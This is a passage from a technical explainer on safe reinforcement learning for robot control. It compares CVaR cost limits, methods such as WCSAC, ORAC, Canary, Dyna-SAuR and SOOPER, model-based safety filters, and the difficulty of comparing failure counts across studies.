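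Tail measures can add more when costs vary in size or build up over an episode, as when a helicopter spends one step or 500 steps too far from its target. Even then, a low enough average limits the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) shows that if costs can't be negative, CVaR is at most the average divided by α, so keeping the average below 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25 over the worst tenth. But policies A and B would both fail that limit on the average and both pass an average limit of 25, while only A passes a CVaR limit of 25.

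### Learning a distribution of costs

An ordinary cost critic predicts only the expected future cost, but CVaR depends on how future costs are distributed. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) used a critic that learns a distribution, though of returns rather than costs. The agent also takes α as an input, so a user can make the trained policy more or less cautious without retraining it.

In 2021, Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which limits the CVaR of cost. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. WCSAC's safety critic predicts the mean μ and variance v of the discounted cost still to come. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), who reimplemented the method for *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give its CVaR estimate as

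μ + √v · φ(z)/α

where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and z is the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 0.1, φ(z)/α is about 1.75. The policy then learns to maximise reward minus this estimate times a Lagrange multiplier.

The formula is exact only if costs follow a normal distribution. Policy B has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 45, so the formula gives 15 + 1.755 × 45 ≈ 94, but the true CVaR is 150. The approximation is least reliable for rare, large costs, which are the main reason to use CVaR.

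A later version of WCSAC learns the quantiles of the cost directly. For the 0.9 quantile, for example, the training loss penalizes an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the critic's prediction settles where 90% of outcomes fall below it. The critic learns many quantiles this way, and the agent averages the highest ones to get CVaR.

These quantiles describe how much outcomes vary but don't account for the critic's uncertainty from limited experience, so if the agent has never encountered a costly outcome in some part of the state space, even the critic's highest quantiles there can be too low.

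### When caution keeps the agent from finding the safe route

A CVaR limit can also make the agent so cautious that it never learns the task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a maze that has two routes to the goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is there. The long route always costs 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route's average cost is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, which meets a limit of 5. Its CVaR over the worst 5% is 20, so only the long route meets a CVaR limit of 5.

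An agent that limited average cost took the short route in all ten training runs. WCSAC found the long route in six of ten runs, but in only three when the chance of a guard was 10%. In its other runs, it took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the cost of the long route and exploring too little to correct the mistake.

Their own method, ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), trains several critics and uses their disagreement as a sign of what it has yet to learn. When collecting data, it shifts its actions towards those with a high

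average reward estimate + β_R · disagreement

and a low

average CVaR estimate − β_C · disagreement

The agent is thus optimistic about both the reward and the cost of unfamiliar actions. ORAC found the long route in all ten runs when the chance of a guard was 15%, and in eight of ten when it was 10%.

ORAC is optimistic about untried actions, whereas the conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues treats them as dangerous. ORAC's optimism may therefore cause more unsafe events while the agent is learning. McCarthy and colleagues say that neither ORAC nor WCSAC guarantees safe exploration, and that both are designed to produce a safe policy after training.

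They also tested ORAC on two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In PointGoal1, a simple robot drives to goals among hazards, and in PointButton1, it must press the right buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. The cost limit was 10 per 400-step episode. The table gives averages over ten runs, each followed by 100 test episodes. The WCSAC and ORAC agents limited CVaR over the worst quarter of outcomes.

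| Method | PointGoal1 reward | Average cost | Cost in worst quarter | PointButton1 reward | Average cost | Cost in worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, average limit | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

The CVaR limits cut the cost of bad episodes by about two thirds, with little loss of reward on PointGoal1. But the average cost fell more, by about three quarters, so the worst quarter of episodes went from costing about twice the average to about two and a half times the average. This suggests that the agents became more careful in general instead of specifically avoiding bad episodes. A stricter limit on the average might have done the same, especially since the SAC agent exceeded the one it had.

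In a building-control task, the agent has to keep a building comfortable, including during rare, random power cuts, under a CVaR limit at the 5% level. ORAC and WCSAC both met the limit but earned much lower rewards (about −1,300 and −1,420) than the agent with a limit on average cost (−606). Both methods reduced average cost by about 19%, but they reduced temperature violations during power cuts by less, about 11% with ORAC and 4% with WCSAC.

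### Limiting bad steps instead of bad episodes

CVaR belongs to a larger family called *optimised certainty equivalents*. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) use this family to set limits in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. For a cost C, each member has the form

the lowest value, over all t, of t + average of g(C − t)

The function g sets how much extra weight costs above t receive. If g(x) is x/α for positive x and 0 otherwise, the result is CVaR, and the best t is the value at risk. For any fixed t, the agent faces an ordinary learning problem with a modified reward, so the method trains a standard learner on that reward, then adjusts t and the Lagrange multiplier, and repeats.

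Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to single steps instead of whole episodes. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps, and policy B's cost of 150 comes from 150 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten. Then 1.5% of all its steps are unsafe, the same share as for a policy with 15 unsafe steps in every episode. Both policies have a CVaR of 0.15 over the worst tenth of steps, so a limit on this measure does not distinguish between them.

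In the navigation tasks, each step is either safe or unsafe, so the argument about crashes applies too. As long as fewer than a fraction α of steps are unsafe, the CVaR limit is just a stricter limit on the average number of unsafe steps. In the walking tasks, the limit applies to speed, which varies, so it does restrict the speed of the fastest steps.

The four navigation tasks used a simple point robot and 5 to 10 million training steps. At the end of training, the robot had no unsafe steps in any task, while an unconstrained learner had between 38 and 207 per episode. The robot earned less reward than the unconstrained learner in three tasks, including 2.6 instead of 24.3 when it had to press buttons, and more in the fourth. Each result is an average over the last ten test episodes. If a quarter of episodes had unsafe steps, all ten would still be safe about 6% of the time, so ten episodes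 are too few to show that the worst tenth is safe.

### The tail contains few samples

In a batch of 100 episodes, the worst tenth contains ten episodes and the worst 2% contains two. A stricter tail measure uses fewer episodes, so its estimate varies more from batch to batch. Keswani and colleagues prove that if a critic's quantile estimates have a typical error of δ, the error in CVaR can be as large as δ/√α. For the worst 1% (α = 0.01), that is ten times δ.

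Tangri and Calliess (2026) address this problem in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their method, Canary, limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a limit d to at most α, which is a limit on value at risk. It uses *Cantelli's inequality*, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(C ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ²/(σ² + x²)

For the right-hand side to be at most α when μ + x = d, the policy has to satisfy

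μ + σ · √(1/α − 1) ≤ d

Canary can estimate μ and σ from every episode in a batch, not just the worst ones. For α = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two standard deviations would be enough. For policy B with α = 0.1, the left-hand side is 15 + 3 × 45 = 150, which equals its CVaR because B has the highest CVaR possible for its mean and standard deviation.

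Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery, and cost is the energy it uses. PointGoal is a version of the navigation task, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares. They set α to 0.02 and ran each method 30 times. A violation here is an episode that exceeds its cost limit, not a failure. The table gives violation rates and rewards, averaged over the second half of training.

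| Method | EcoAnt violations / reward | PointGoal violations / reward | IcyLake violations / reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 81 | 1.1% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 0.67 |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8% / 123 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 0.93 |
| PPO with a CVaR limit | 4.8% / 48 | 4.5% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 1.00 |
| CPO limiting the violation rate | 3.0% / 203 | 6.0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 0.96 |
| PPO without a limit | 69.4% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 1.00 |

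Canary was the only method whose average rate was clearly below 2% in all three tasks. It met the limit in every EcoAnt run and in 87% of runs on the other two tasks. On PointGoal, CPO with a CVaR limit did so just as often.

Canary's caution also reduced its reward to about 6% of the unconstrained learner's on EcoAnt and PointGoal. Its EcoAnt violation rate was a tenth of what the limit allowed, so a less cautious method might have earned more reward and still met the limit. But given the costs Canary incurred, assuming a normal distribution would predict violation rates about two million times too low on EcoAnt and 30,000 times too low on PointGoal.

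These figures cover violations only in the second half of training, and agents usually have the most violations in the first half. In a separate IcyLake test with 500 runs per setting, a stricter α made the final policy safer, but the violation rate took about 20,000 steps to fall from 30% to 10% whatever the value of α.

Canary extends CPO's bound on how far an update can exceed the constraint. That bound goes to infinity as the discount factor for cost approaches 1, the value used in the experiments, so it guarantees nothing for them. Canary's statistical advantage over a CVaR limit also requires the share of episodes with any cost to exceed α. For a helicopter whose only cost is a rare crash, that share is the crash rate, and the estimates of μ and σ depend on the same few crashes as any other measure.

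### Using actual costs to set the penalty

Early in training, a critic may underestimate the tail because it has trained on few bad episodes. WCSAC bases its Lagrange multiplier on the critic's estimate, so an underestimate keeps the penalty too small. Keswani and colleagues' Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic adjusts the multiplier λ by the usual rule, but uses the CVaR of recent episodes' actual costs in place of the average cost. A bad episode therefore raises the penalty even if the critic did not predict it. The critic still estimates which actions are risky. The method also adds random noise while training its reward critics, which keeps their estimates diverse and is meant to help the agent avoid poor solutions.

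The researchers held λ fixed for roughly the first 105,000 steps (about 100 full-length episodes), so the correction starts only after the agent has had time to make many of its early mistakes.

The method was trained five times on each of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks and tested for 30 episodes after each run. Its average cost after training ranged from 0 to 19, below the limit of 25, and was lowest or tied for lowest on seven tasks. WCSAC had a lower cost on the other three. On PointGoal1, WCSAC's cost was 3.2 compared with the method's 16.9, but it earned half as much reward.

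The method limits CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, but the results for the ten tasks are averages. On PointGoal1, an average of 16.9 could go with a CVaR as high as 33.8, so it doesn't show that the method met its limit. In a driving simulator with random traffic, no method met a limit of 0.1 unsafe events per episode. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to collisions that the traffic makes unavoidable.

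One of their tests compared tail limits with an average limit during training by varying α from 0.2 to 1, where 1 means an ordinary average, and keeping the rest of the method the same. A smaller α lowered the average cost during training, while the agent with α = 1 often exceeded the limit. Rewards were similar. This is good evidence that a CVaR limit can make training safer, but a smaller α is also stricter overall, so an average limit below 25 might have had the same effect.

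### When the worst episodes can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst outcomes directly, running 100 episodes per test after training. They first tested five standard methods that limit average cost, on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so their averages alone would have shown that they were unsafe. The exception was CPO on PointGoal1, whose average cost was 19 but whose worst tenth averaged 139, much like policy B.

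Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter limit on PointGoal1:

- blocking the pursuit of reward in states from which the robot could not stay safe
- telling the agent how much of its cost budget was left, as in Saute RL
- setting the Lagrange multiplier by the worst recent episodes
- learning quantiles of cost for each state and action

None of the tested settings brought the worst tenth of episodes within the cost limit. As the penalty grew, reward fell to almost nothing, but the cost of the worst tenth stayed at about 130 or more. A robot that no longer pursues its goal can still drift into a hazard and stay there, which may explain the remaining cost. In the highest-cost navigation episodes that the researchers plotted, cost built up over much of the episode, which fits this explanation.

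Small samples may have contributed. The multiplier in the third method depended on the worst tenth of the last ten episodes, which is a single episode. Some of the methods drew a quarter of each training batch from the 10% of stored steps with the highest cost, to give the critic more examples of such steps.

Results were much better for walking and running robots with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming used a variant of ORAC with a fixed penalty on CVaR over the worst quarter of outcomes. This variant kept the worst tenth of outcomes within the limit in every run on three robots and in four of five runs on the fourth. The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives averages over three runs.

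| Method | HalfCheetah return | Cost in worst tenth | Hopper return | Cost in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR penalty, optimistic exploration | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| Average-cost penalty, optimistic exploration | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| CVaR penalty, ordinary exploration | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |
| SAC with an average limit of 25 | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |

On both robots, a penalty on average cost limited the worst outcomes as well as a penalty on CVaR did. The HalfCheetah returns are not quite comparable because the full method trained for half as long. All three variants used a fixed penalty weight chosen for the task, which may have mattered more than the choice of risk measure.

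Lowering the limit on average cost also controlled the worst outcomes in some cases. In single training runs, SAC had no cost in the worst tenth of outcomes on HalfCheetah with a limit of 10, and on Hopper with a limit of 5. On HalfCheetah, it earned less reward than the methods with a fixed penalty. PPO with a limit of 5 also controlled the worst outcomes on Hopper, but none of the tested limits did so for PPO on HalfCheetah.

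A CVaR penalty was not enough by itself. Tetteh and Fleming's version of WCSAC controlled the worst outcomes on HalfCheetah but left the worst tenth on Hopper at 180. On Ant, it met the limit with a return of −683, so the robot had not learned to run. Keswani and colleagues' WCSAC earned 2,846 on the same task. They used the quantile version and let the multiplier adjust, while Tetteh and Fleming used the normal approximation and a fixed weight. The details of a method can therefore matter more than whether it uses CVaR.

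Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can limit its worst outcomes without losing reward if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. With their ORAC variant, all test episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d stayed within the cost limit, and most earned a high return. On PointButton1, only 7% stayed within the limit. On PointGoal2, a harder navigation task, the safe episodes earned almost no reward.

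This pattern describes the trained policies but doesn't explain why navigation is harder. Methods controlled the tail only on walking and running tasks, so other differences between these tasks and navigation could be responsible. For example, a running robot can slow down whenever it nears the speed limit, while a navigating robot faces a new layout of hazards in each episode. In single runs on PointGoal1 with one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27, but the cost of the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 to 177, exceeding the limit even with one hazard.

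Longer training might help. McCarthy and colleagues' ORAC agent averaged a cost of 10.0 over the worst quarter of PointGoal1 episodes and still earned a high reward. Their limit of 10 per 400 steps allows the same cost per step as 25 per 1,000, but they trained for 5 million steps, while Tetteh and Fleming trained for 1 million. McCarthy and colleagues also used a longer simulation time step and a less extreme part of the tail. With that average for the worst quarter, the worst tenth could have averaged up to 25, two and a half times their limit.

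## Can a model of the environment keep failures near zero?

A tail measure needs examples of bad episodes, just as a safety critic needs examples of failures. An agent with a model of its environment can generate many of these examples itself. The model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so the agent can try a risky action in the model first and avoid it on the real machine if the model predicts a crash.

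In a 2026 experiment, an agent that used a model of its environment had at most one failure per training run while balancing a pole on a cart. But it started with 30,000 steps of data that researchers had collected without any protection against failure, and a walking robot needed 4 million steps of such data. A model is useful only where it is accurate, and making it accurate takes data from the real machine.

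### Predicting several futures

A learned model can be badly wrong in states where it has little data. Researchers usually detect this by training several models on the same data and checking where they disagree. Suppose seven models predict how far the helicopter will tilt ten steps after a strong command. Six predict between 22 and 25 degrees, and one predicts 33, which is past the crash limit of 30. A cautious agent rejects the command because one model predicts a crash. It might also reject a command for which all seven predictions are safe but far apart, since none of them can be trusted.

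Disagreement between models is different from randomness in the environment. If all seven models predict the same wide range of outcomes, the helicopter is probably in gusty air, and more data will not narrow the range. If each predicts something different, more data should reduce the disagreement.

Earlier work mostly used *Gaussian processes*, statistical models whose predictions come with error bars that widen away from the data. Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (*Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, 2019) used one to estimate the probability that a candidate policy would break a safety limit, and ran a policy on the real system only if it looked safe. Gaussian processes learn from little data, but the standard calculation takes time that grows with the cube of the number of data points. For millions of steps, researchers usually use sets of neural networks instead.

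### How far ahead should the agent look?

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) uses a much simpler model. Its agents move around a grid and count how often each action in each square leads to each next square. The designer also supplies a *prior*, which works like a set of imaginary observations made before training. If the prior contains 12 moves in the intended direction and one for each of four other outcomes, the agent initially gives each of those four a probability of 1/16, or 6.25%.

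Before acting, the agent estimates the probability that an action will lead to an error state within m steps, assuming that it acts as safely as it can afterwards. It also calculates the variance V of this estimate, which is large when it has few observations. It accepts the action if

estimated risk + √(V · C/(1 − C)) ≤ highest acceptable risk

where C is the confidence it requires. The formula comes from Cantelli's inequality, which Canary also uses. With an estimated risk of 0.1, V = 0.01 and C = 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.3, so a limit of 0.33 allows the action. With C = 0.9 it is 0.4, and the agent rejects the action. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

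In one task, the agent had to cross a narrow bridge between error states, and 4% of its moves went in a random direction. The table gives averages over ten agents.

| Prior | Highest acceptable risk | Failures | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 54.2 | 500 |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 417.9 | 1,500 |
| Rough | 0.33 | 32.1 | 500 |
| Rough | 0.01 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 14.4 | 500 |
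| Accurate | 0.0033 | 1.1 | 500 |

At a limit of 0.01, the rough prior led to far fewer failures than the accurate one because it overestimated the chance of slipping. It assigned a 6.25% probability to slipping in each wrong direction, when the true figure was 1%, so the agent kept an extra square away from danger.

The strict limit backfired when the agent had no prior knowledge. Every action near danger looked too risky, so the agent picked one at random and, if that went well, never tried another. One agent chose to stand still near the danger and did so on every visit until it slipped away.

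Mitta and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent looked in a small Pac-Man maze, where the agent fails if a ghost catches it. The agent failed in 77 of 311 episodes when it looked two steps ahead, and in 68 of 275 when it looked three steps ahead. The extra step may have let the agent get away from the ghost sooner, but the researchers point out that a longer horizon also raises risk estimates in general, so the extra step may have acted only as a stricter threshold.

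The experiment can't settle this, because there was only one agent per setting. Training also stopped once 75% of all episodes had succeeded, so about a quarter of the episodes had to be failures in both cases. The nine fewer failures mean only that the second agent reached that threshold 36 episodes sooner. The maze is also much simpler than robot control. It has about 4,000 states and five actions, so the agent can count what happens in each state, which is impossible with the helicopter's continuous state.

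### Why the model and the safe region grow together

An agent that stays where its model is accurate will not learn much unless it enlarges that area. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) analyse how the area can grow and where it stops growing.

For each state and action, the model gives a set of possible next states. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs in which every state is safe and every possible next state is paired with at least one action in the zone. An agent in the zone can therefore stay in it forever.

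Suppose the model predicts that a command at 20 degrees of tilt could leave the helicopter anywhere between 18 and 31 degrees. That command is outside the zone, because the helicopter crashes at 31 degrees. If better data narrow the range to between 20 and 23 degrees, the command may fall inside it. A more accurate model therefore enlarges the zone. Since the agent can collect data only inside the zone, enlarging it lets the agent collect more data and improve the model further.

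The process works only if the agent can use data from inside the zone to learn about what lies outside it. Yang and colleagues assume that the environment changes gradually, so that two state-action pairs a distance x apart lead to next states at most L · x apart. With L = 2, a command that differs by 0.5 from one recorded in the same state must lead to a state within 1 of the recorded result. Their algorithm, SEE (safe equilibrium exploration), uses this rule to eliminate possible next states, recalculates the zone, and repeats both steps until neither the possible next states nor the zone changes. The final zone can be smaller than the truly safe region, and the agent can't safely enlarge it without further assumptions.

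SEE had no violations on three small tasks without randomness. It found the entire feasible zone when pushing a point along a line, and 96% of it when steering a unicycle around an obstacle. With a pendulum, it stopped at 52%. That could be the most that safe exploration allows, or an approximation in the algorithm could have stopped it early.

How much the agent finds can depend heavily on the value of L. In the task with the point, the true value was 1.73.

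| Value of L given to SEE | Share of the feasible zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 0.8% |

Overestimating L by 16% stopped exploration almost at once. Underestimating it is worse for safety, because the algorithm may rule out the state that actually comes next. A designer who doesn't know L has to start with a high estimate and lower it carefully.

Initial knowledge mattered just as much. When SEE started with exact knowledge of the point's behaviour for only one state, at rest in the centre, it found 0.04% of the zone. When this knowledge covered states within two grid units and actions within one, it found the whole zone. SEE also has to go through every combination of state and action, so it can't be used on the helicopter in this form.

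### A safety filter trained inside the model

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to larger problems with neural networks. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, is named after Dyna, a 1991 design in which an agent also learns from experience generated by its own model. It needs a definition of failure and some initial data, but it doesn't need a teacher during training. It repeats four steps:

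1. Train seven networks on all the data so far, each predicting a range of next states.
2. Train a safety filter entirely inside this model, until it stops improving.
3. Train the control policy with the filter correcting its actions, partly in the model and partly over 40,000 steps in the real environment.
4. Add the new data and start again.

The model counts as certain about an action if the uncertainty from disagreement between the networks is below a threshold. Training penalises the filter for leaving the region where the model is certain, just as it does for a failure. As new data enlarge this region, the filter can allow more actions.

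The filter divides the possible actions with a straight boundary and allows those on one side. If the control policy proposes an action on the other side, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one. On the cart, the action is a single force between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and the filter outputs a number u between −1 and 1. For positive u, the force has to be at least

2u − 1

With u = 0.25, the filter allows any force above −0.5. With u = 0.75, the cart has to push right with a force of at least 0.5. A negative u works the same way in the other direction. For robots with several motors, u has one component per motor, and its magnitude sets how strict the filter is.

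This choice of output was essential, because the filter never became reliable when it had to learn the boundary's direction and position as separate numbers.

The filter earns 1 for every step in which the machine stays both safe and certain, and loses 100 when it doesn't. A small penalty for strictness keeps it from blocking actions unnecessarily. If Q is the return the filter expects, the average time until the machine leaves the safe and certain region is at least

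log((1 − (1 − γ)Q)/2) / log γ

With γ = 0.99 and Q = 50, this is about 138 steps, provided that the estimate of Q is correct.

The filter is trained mostly on simulated runs that start in difficult or useful states. For the cart, 30% of these runs start shortly before the point where an earlier one failed, and 65% start in states from high-reward runs. When Eisele and colleagues removed both kinds of starting state, the cart had more real failures.

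### Few failures after a large head start

In the CartPole task, the agent had to move the cart to within 0.7 of the end of its track without letting the pole lean more than 24 degrees. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs and had the highest return of the safe methods compared. The initial data came from far from the goal, so the certain region had to grow considerably before the agent could reach the goal.

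The second task was Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors. It fails if it leans more than about 52 degrees, or if its body gets too low or too high. The upper limit makes the task harder because the robot can't correct too high a jump once it is in the air. Dyna-SAuR earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian. Eisele and colleagues show Walker's failures only as curves on a logarithmic scale and give no totals.

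On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR accumulated at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures than each of the three methods they compared it with:

- PPO-Lagrangian
- DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by trial and error instead of from a model
- Infoprop-Dyna, which uses a model but has no protection

Infoprop-Dyna earned higher returns than all the safe methods. Dyna-SAuR was the only method in the comparison that combined a model with protection, so it is unclear how it would compare with others that do, such as SOOPER.

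The failure counts also exclude failures that occurred while the initial data was collected. To produce this data, Eisele and colleagues ran a stabilising controller without safety constraints, added noise to its actions, and replaced every second action with a random one. This took 30,000 steps on the cart and 4 million on Walker. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL had the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but on a real robot the uncounted failures could cause damage.

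Data recorded earlier for another purpose could replace this phase, but they would need to cover a wide range of actions. The filter allows every action on one side of its boundary, so the model has to be accurate for a large share of possible actions in each state. This takes far more data with six motors than with one. The data don't need to cover many states, though, and Walker learned a gait that was not in its initial data.

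The certain region also grew less on Walker than on the cart, and the return started high but stagnated. Eisele and colleagues call this a limitation of the method in high-dimensional spaces. Part of the reason may be that the agent never deliberately seeks out uncertain states. Enlarging the region takes data from near its edge, but the filter learns to keep the robot away from there. The researchers suggest more active exploration as a next step.

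Dyna-SAuR comes with no proof that the real machine will stay safe. In one CartPole run, the researchers checked the model's predictions on two grids of 81 by 81 states, with 32 random actions in each state. Wherever the model counted as certain, its next-step error was below 0.01. This is reassuring for CartPole, but they report no such check for Walker, where errors are probably harder to rule out.

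### Falling back on a safe policy

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, seeks out uncertainty. It can do so because it has a safe policy to draw on, called a policy prior. This policy may come from a simulator that doesn't quite match the real machine, or from recorded data.

The teacher takes over when the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost reaches the budget. Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has used 10, and there is no discounting. If the forecast is 12 for the agent taking its next action and the teacher acting from then on, the total is 22 and the agent goes ahead. If model uncertainty about that action adds 4 to the forecast, the total is 26 and the teacher takes over.

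The agent plans inside the model, where an episode ends as soon as the teacher would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the teacher would go on to earn, so it has a reason to avoid a takeover only when it can do better than the teacher. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from those states reduce the uncertainty, which lowers the forecasts and lets the agent go further next time, much as SEE's zone grows.

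Wendl and colleagues also prove that the average reward lost relative to the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as training continues. This proof and their guarantee on expected cost both assume normally distributed noise, an environment that changes gradually at a known maximum rate, and error bars that are correct everywhere.

The guarantee on cost also requires a large penalty for uncertainty. In a system with four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a noise level of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the weight on uncertainty is about 3,000, even if the error bars need no widening. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds 3 to the forecast cost of a single step. The agent could act only where its model is almost perfect.

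Like any limit on average cost, the budget still allows some crashes. With a budget of zero, the rule would give the teacher control of every step.

SOOPER stayed within its cost budget throughout training on five simulated tasks where the teacher had learned under different physics. Its final reward matched or beat that of every other method that met the budget. It also worked with camera images as input and with a teacher trained on 2 million recorded steps.

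The most important test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to get past three tyres to reach its goal. The teacher came from a simulator. In five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice the teacher's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. Wendl and colleagues report costs instead of collisions, so the result doesn't show how often the car hit a tyre.

### Limiting how far a new policy can depart

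An agent can also use data from a safe policy without modelling the environment at all. In *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), the agent compares how likely a new policy and a safe one are to choose each action. It then limits the new policy's probabilities to

min(new policy's probability, β × safe policy's probability)

and rescales them so that they add up to 1. A small β keeps the agent close to the safe policy, and a large one lets it follow the new policy.

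Suppose the helicopter can choose between a careful and a bold manoeuvre. The safe policy picks the bold one 2% of the time, and the new policy picks it 60% of the time. With β = 5, the bold manoeuvre is capped at 10% and the careful one stays at 40%. Rescaling turns these into 20% and 80%. If the bold manoeuvre fails 10% of the time and the careful one 1%, the risk of failure is 1.2% for the safe policy, 2.8% for the capped policy and 6.4% for the new one.

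These failure rates are unknown, but the agent can estimate the capped policy's risk from the safe policy's records. It gives each recorded bold manoeuvre a weight of 10, because the capped policy would choose it ten times as often, and each careful one a weight of about 0.8. It then adds one imaginary failure with the largest weight to allow for what the records don't include. The agent starts with a small β and raises it, stopping before the estimate exceeds the acceptable risk.

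The amount of data therefore affects how far the agent may go. With 1,000 typical records, the imaginary failure raises the estimate for β = 5 from 2.8% to about 3.8%, so a 3% limit would rule out that setting. With 10,000 records, the estimate is 2.9%, so the agent can use β = 5.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average risk exceeds the chosen limit by at most an amount that depends on how stable β is. If replacing one record changes β by 10% on average, a limit of 3% guarantees a risk of at most 12.7%. The proof uses exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments approximate them.

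The method kept risk near its target when selecting training examples for three prediction tasks. One task used data about a robot arm, but the agent only chose which records to learn from and did not move an arm. In a simulation of designing biological molecules, the share of unusable designs rose above 80% without the method. Moderate limits reduced that share and slightly improved the best designs, probably because the agent wasted fewer attempts.

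Robot control would be harder, because small differences between the new policy and the safe one multiply over many steps. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the safe one to choose each action in a 100-step flight, it is about 14,000 times as likely to produce that sequence of actions. A few recorded flights could then dominate the risk estimate. Daneshmand and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to reweight the actions of a randomised recovery policy.

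## Can failure counts from different studies be compared?

SafeExplorer cut falls by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah, while the conservative safety critic cut failure rates by at most 50%, a factor of two. These figures don't show which method is safer, because they were measured against different baselines. Daneshmand and colleagues compared SafeExplorer with a learner that had no protection, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their critic with other safe exploration methods. The two studies also used different robots and definitions of failure, and gave their agents different kinds of help.

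Failure counts are useful for comparing methods within a study that tests them under the same conditions. They can rarely be used to rank methods across studies, partly because most counts leave out failures that happened before the main training run. When Daneshmand and colleagues included these earlier failures, the reduction in failures on Ant dropped from a factor of 43 to a factor of 2.

### Six designs side by side

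All six studies in the table trained their agents in simulation.

| Study | Task | What counts as a failure | Training length | Runs | Prior knowledge | Baseline for the main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández, PR-SRL | Helicopter | Crossing a limit on speed, position, rotation or tilt | 5,000 flights of up to 6,000 steps | 10 | Safe teacher | PI-SRL, with the same teacher |
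| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Two mazes, two pushing tasks, walking | 25 steps in traps, a toppled or out-of-bounds block, a fall | More than 500 episodes of up to 500 steps | 4 | Failure signal; for walking, a controller that can stand | Earlier safe exploration methods |
| Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues | Pole balancing | Pole leans too far or cart leaves its track | 500,000 steps | 3 for each of 4 safety policies | Safety policy trained in a simulator | Learner without protection |
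| Daneshmand and colleagues | HalfCheetah, Ant, Go1 | Body height or tilt outside set limits | 8, 8 and 16 million steps | 10 | Recovery policy, distance measure, final radius | PPO without recovery |
| Eisele and colleagues | Cart and pole, Walker | Leaving the track, leaning too far, body too low or too high | Blocks of 40,000 steps | 10 | Data from 30,000 or 4 million steps | Three learners, one without protection |
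| Tomilin and colleagues, CRAX | Eight tasks | None; they measure cost above 25 per episode | 500 million steps | 10 | Cost signal | The cost limit itself |

Studies that use the same robot can still define failure differently. In CRAX, an Ant episode ends when the body's height leaves the range from 0.2 to 1.0 metres. Daneshmand and colleagues use a range from 0.3 to 1.5 metres. An Ant at 0.25 metres therefore counts as a failure only in their study, while an Ant that jumps to 1.2 metres counts as a failure only in CRAX.

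The gap is even wider for pole balancing. PI-SRL's agent failed if the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 metres from the centre. Eisele and colleagues double both limits and put the goal 4.1 metres from the centre, so a cart that reaches it has already failed by the older definition.

Even the unit of training length can change which robot ranks as safer. SafeExplorer's Ant fell 108 times per million steps, and its Go1 fell 52 times. But a step lasts five times as long on Ant, so the Go1 fell more than twice as often as Ant per hour of simulated movement.

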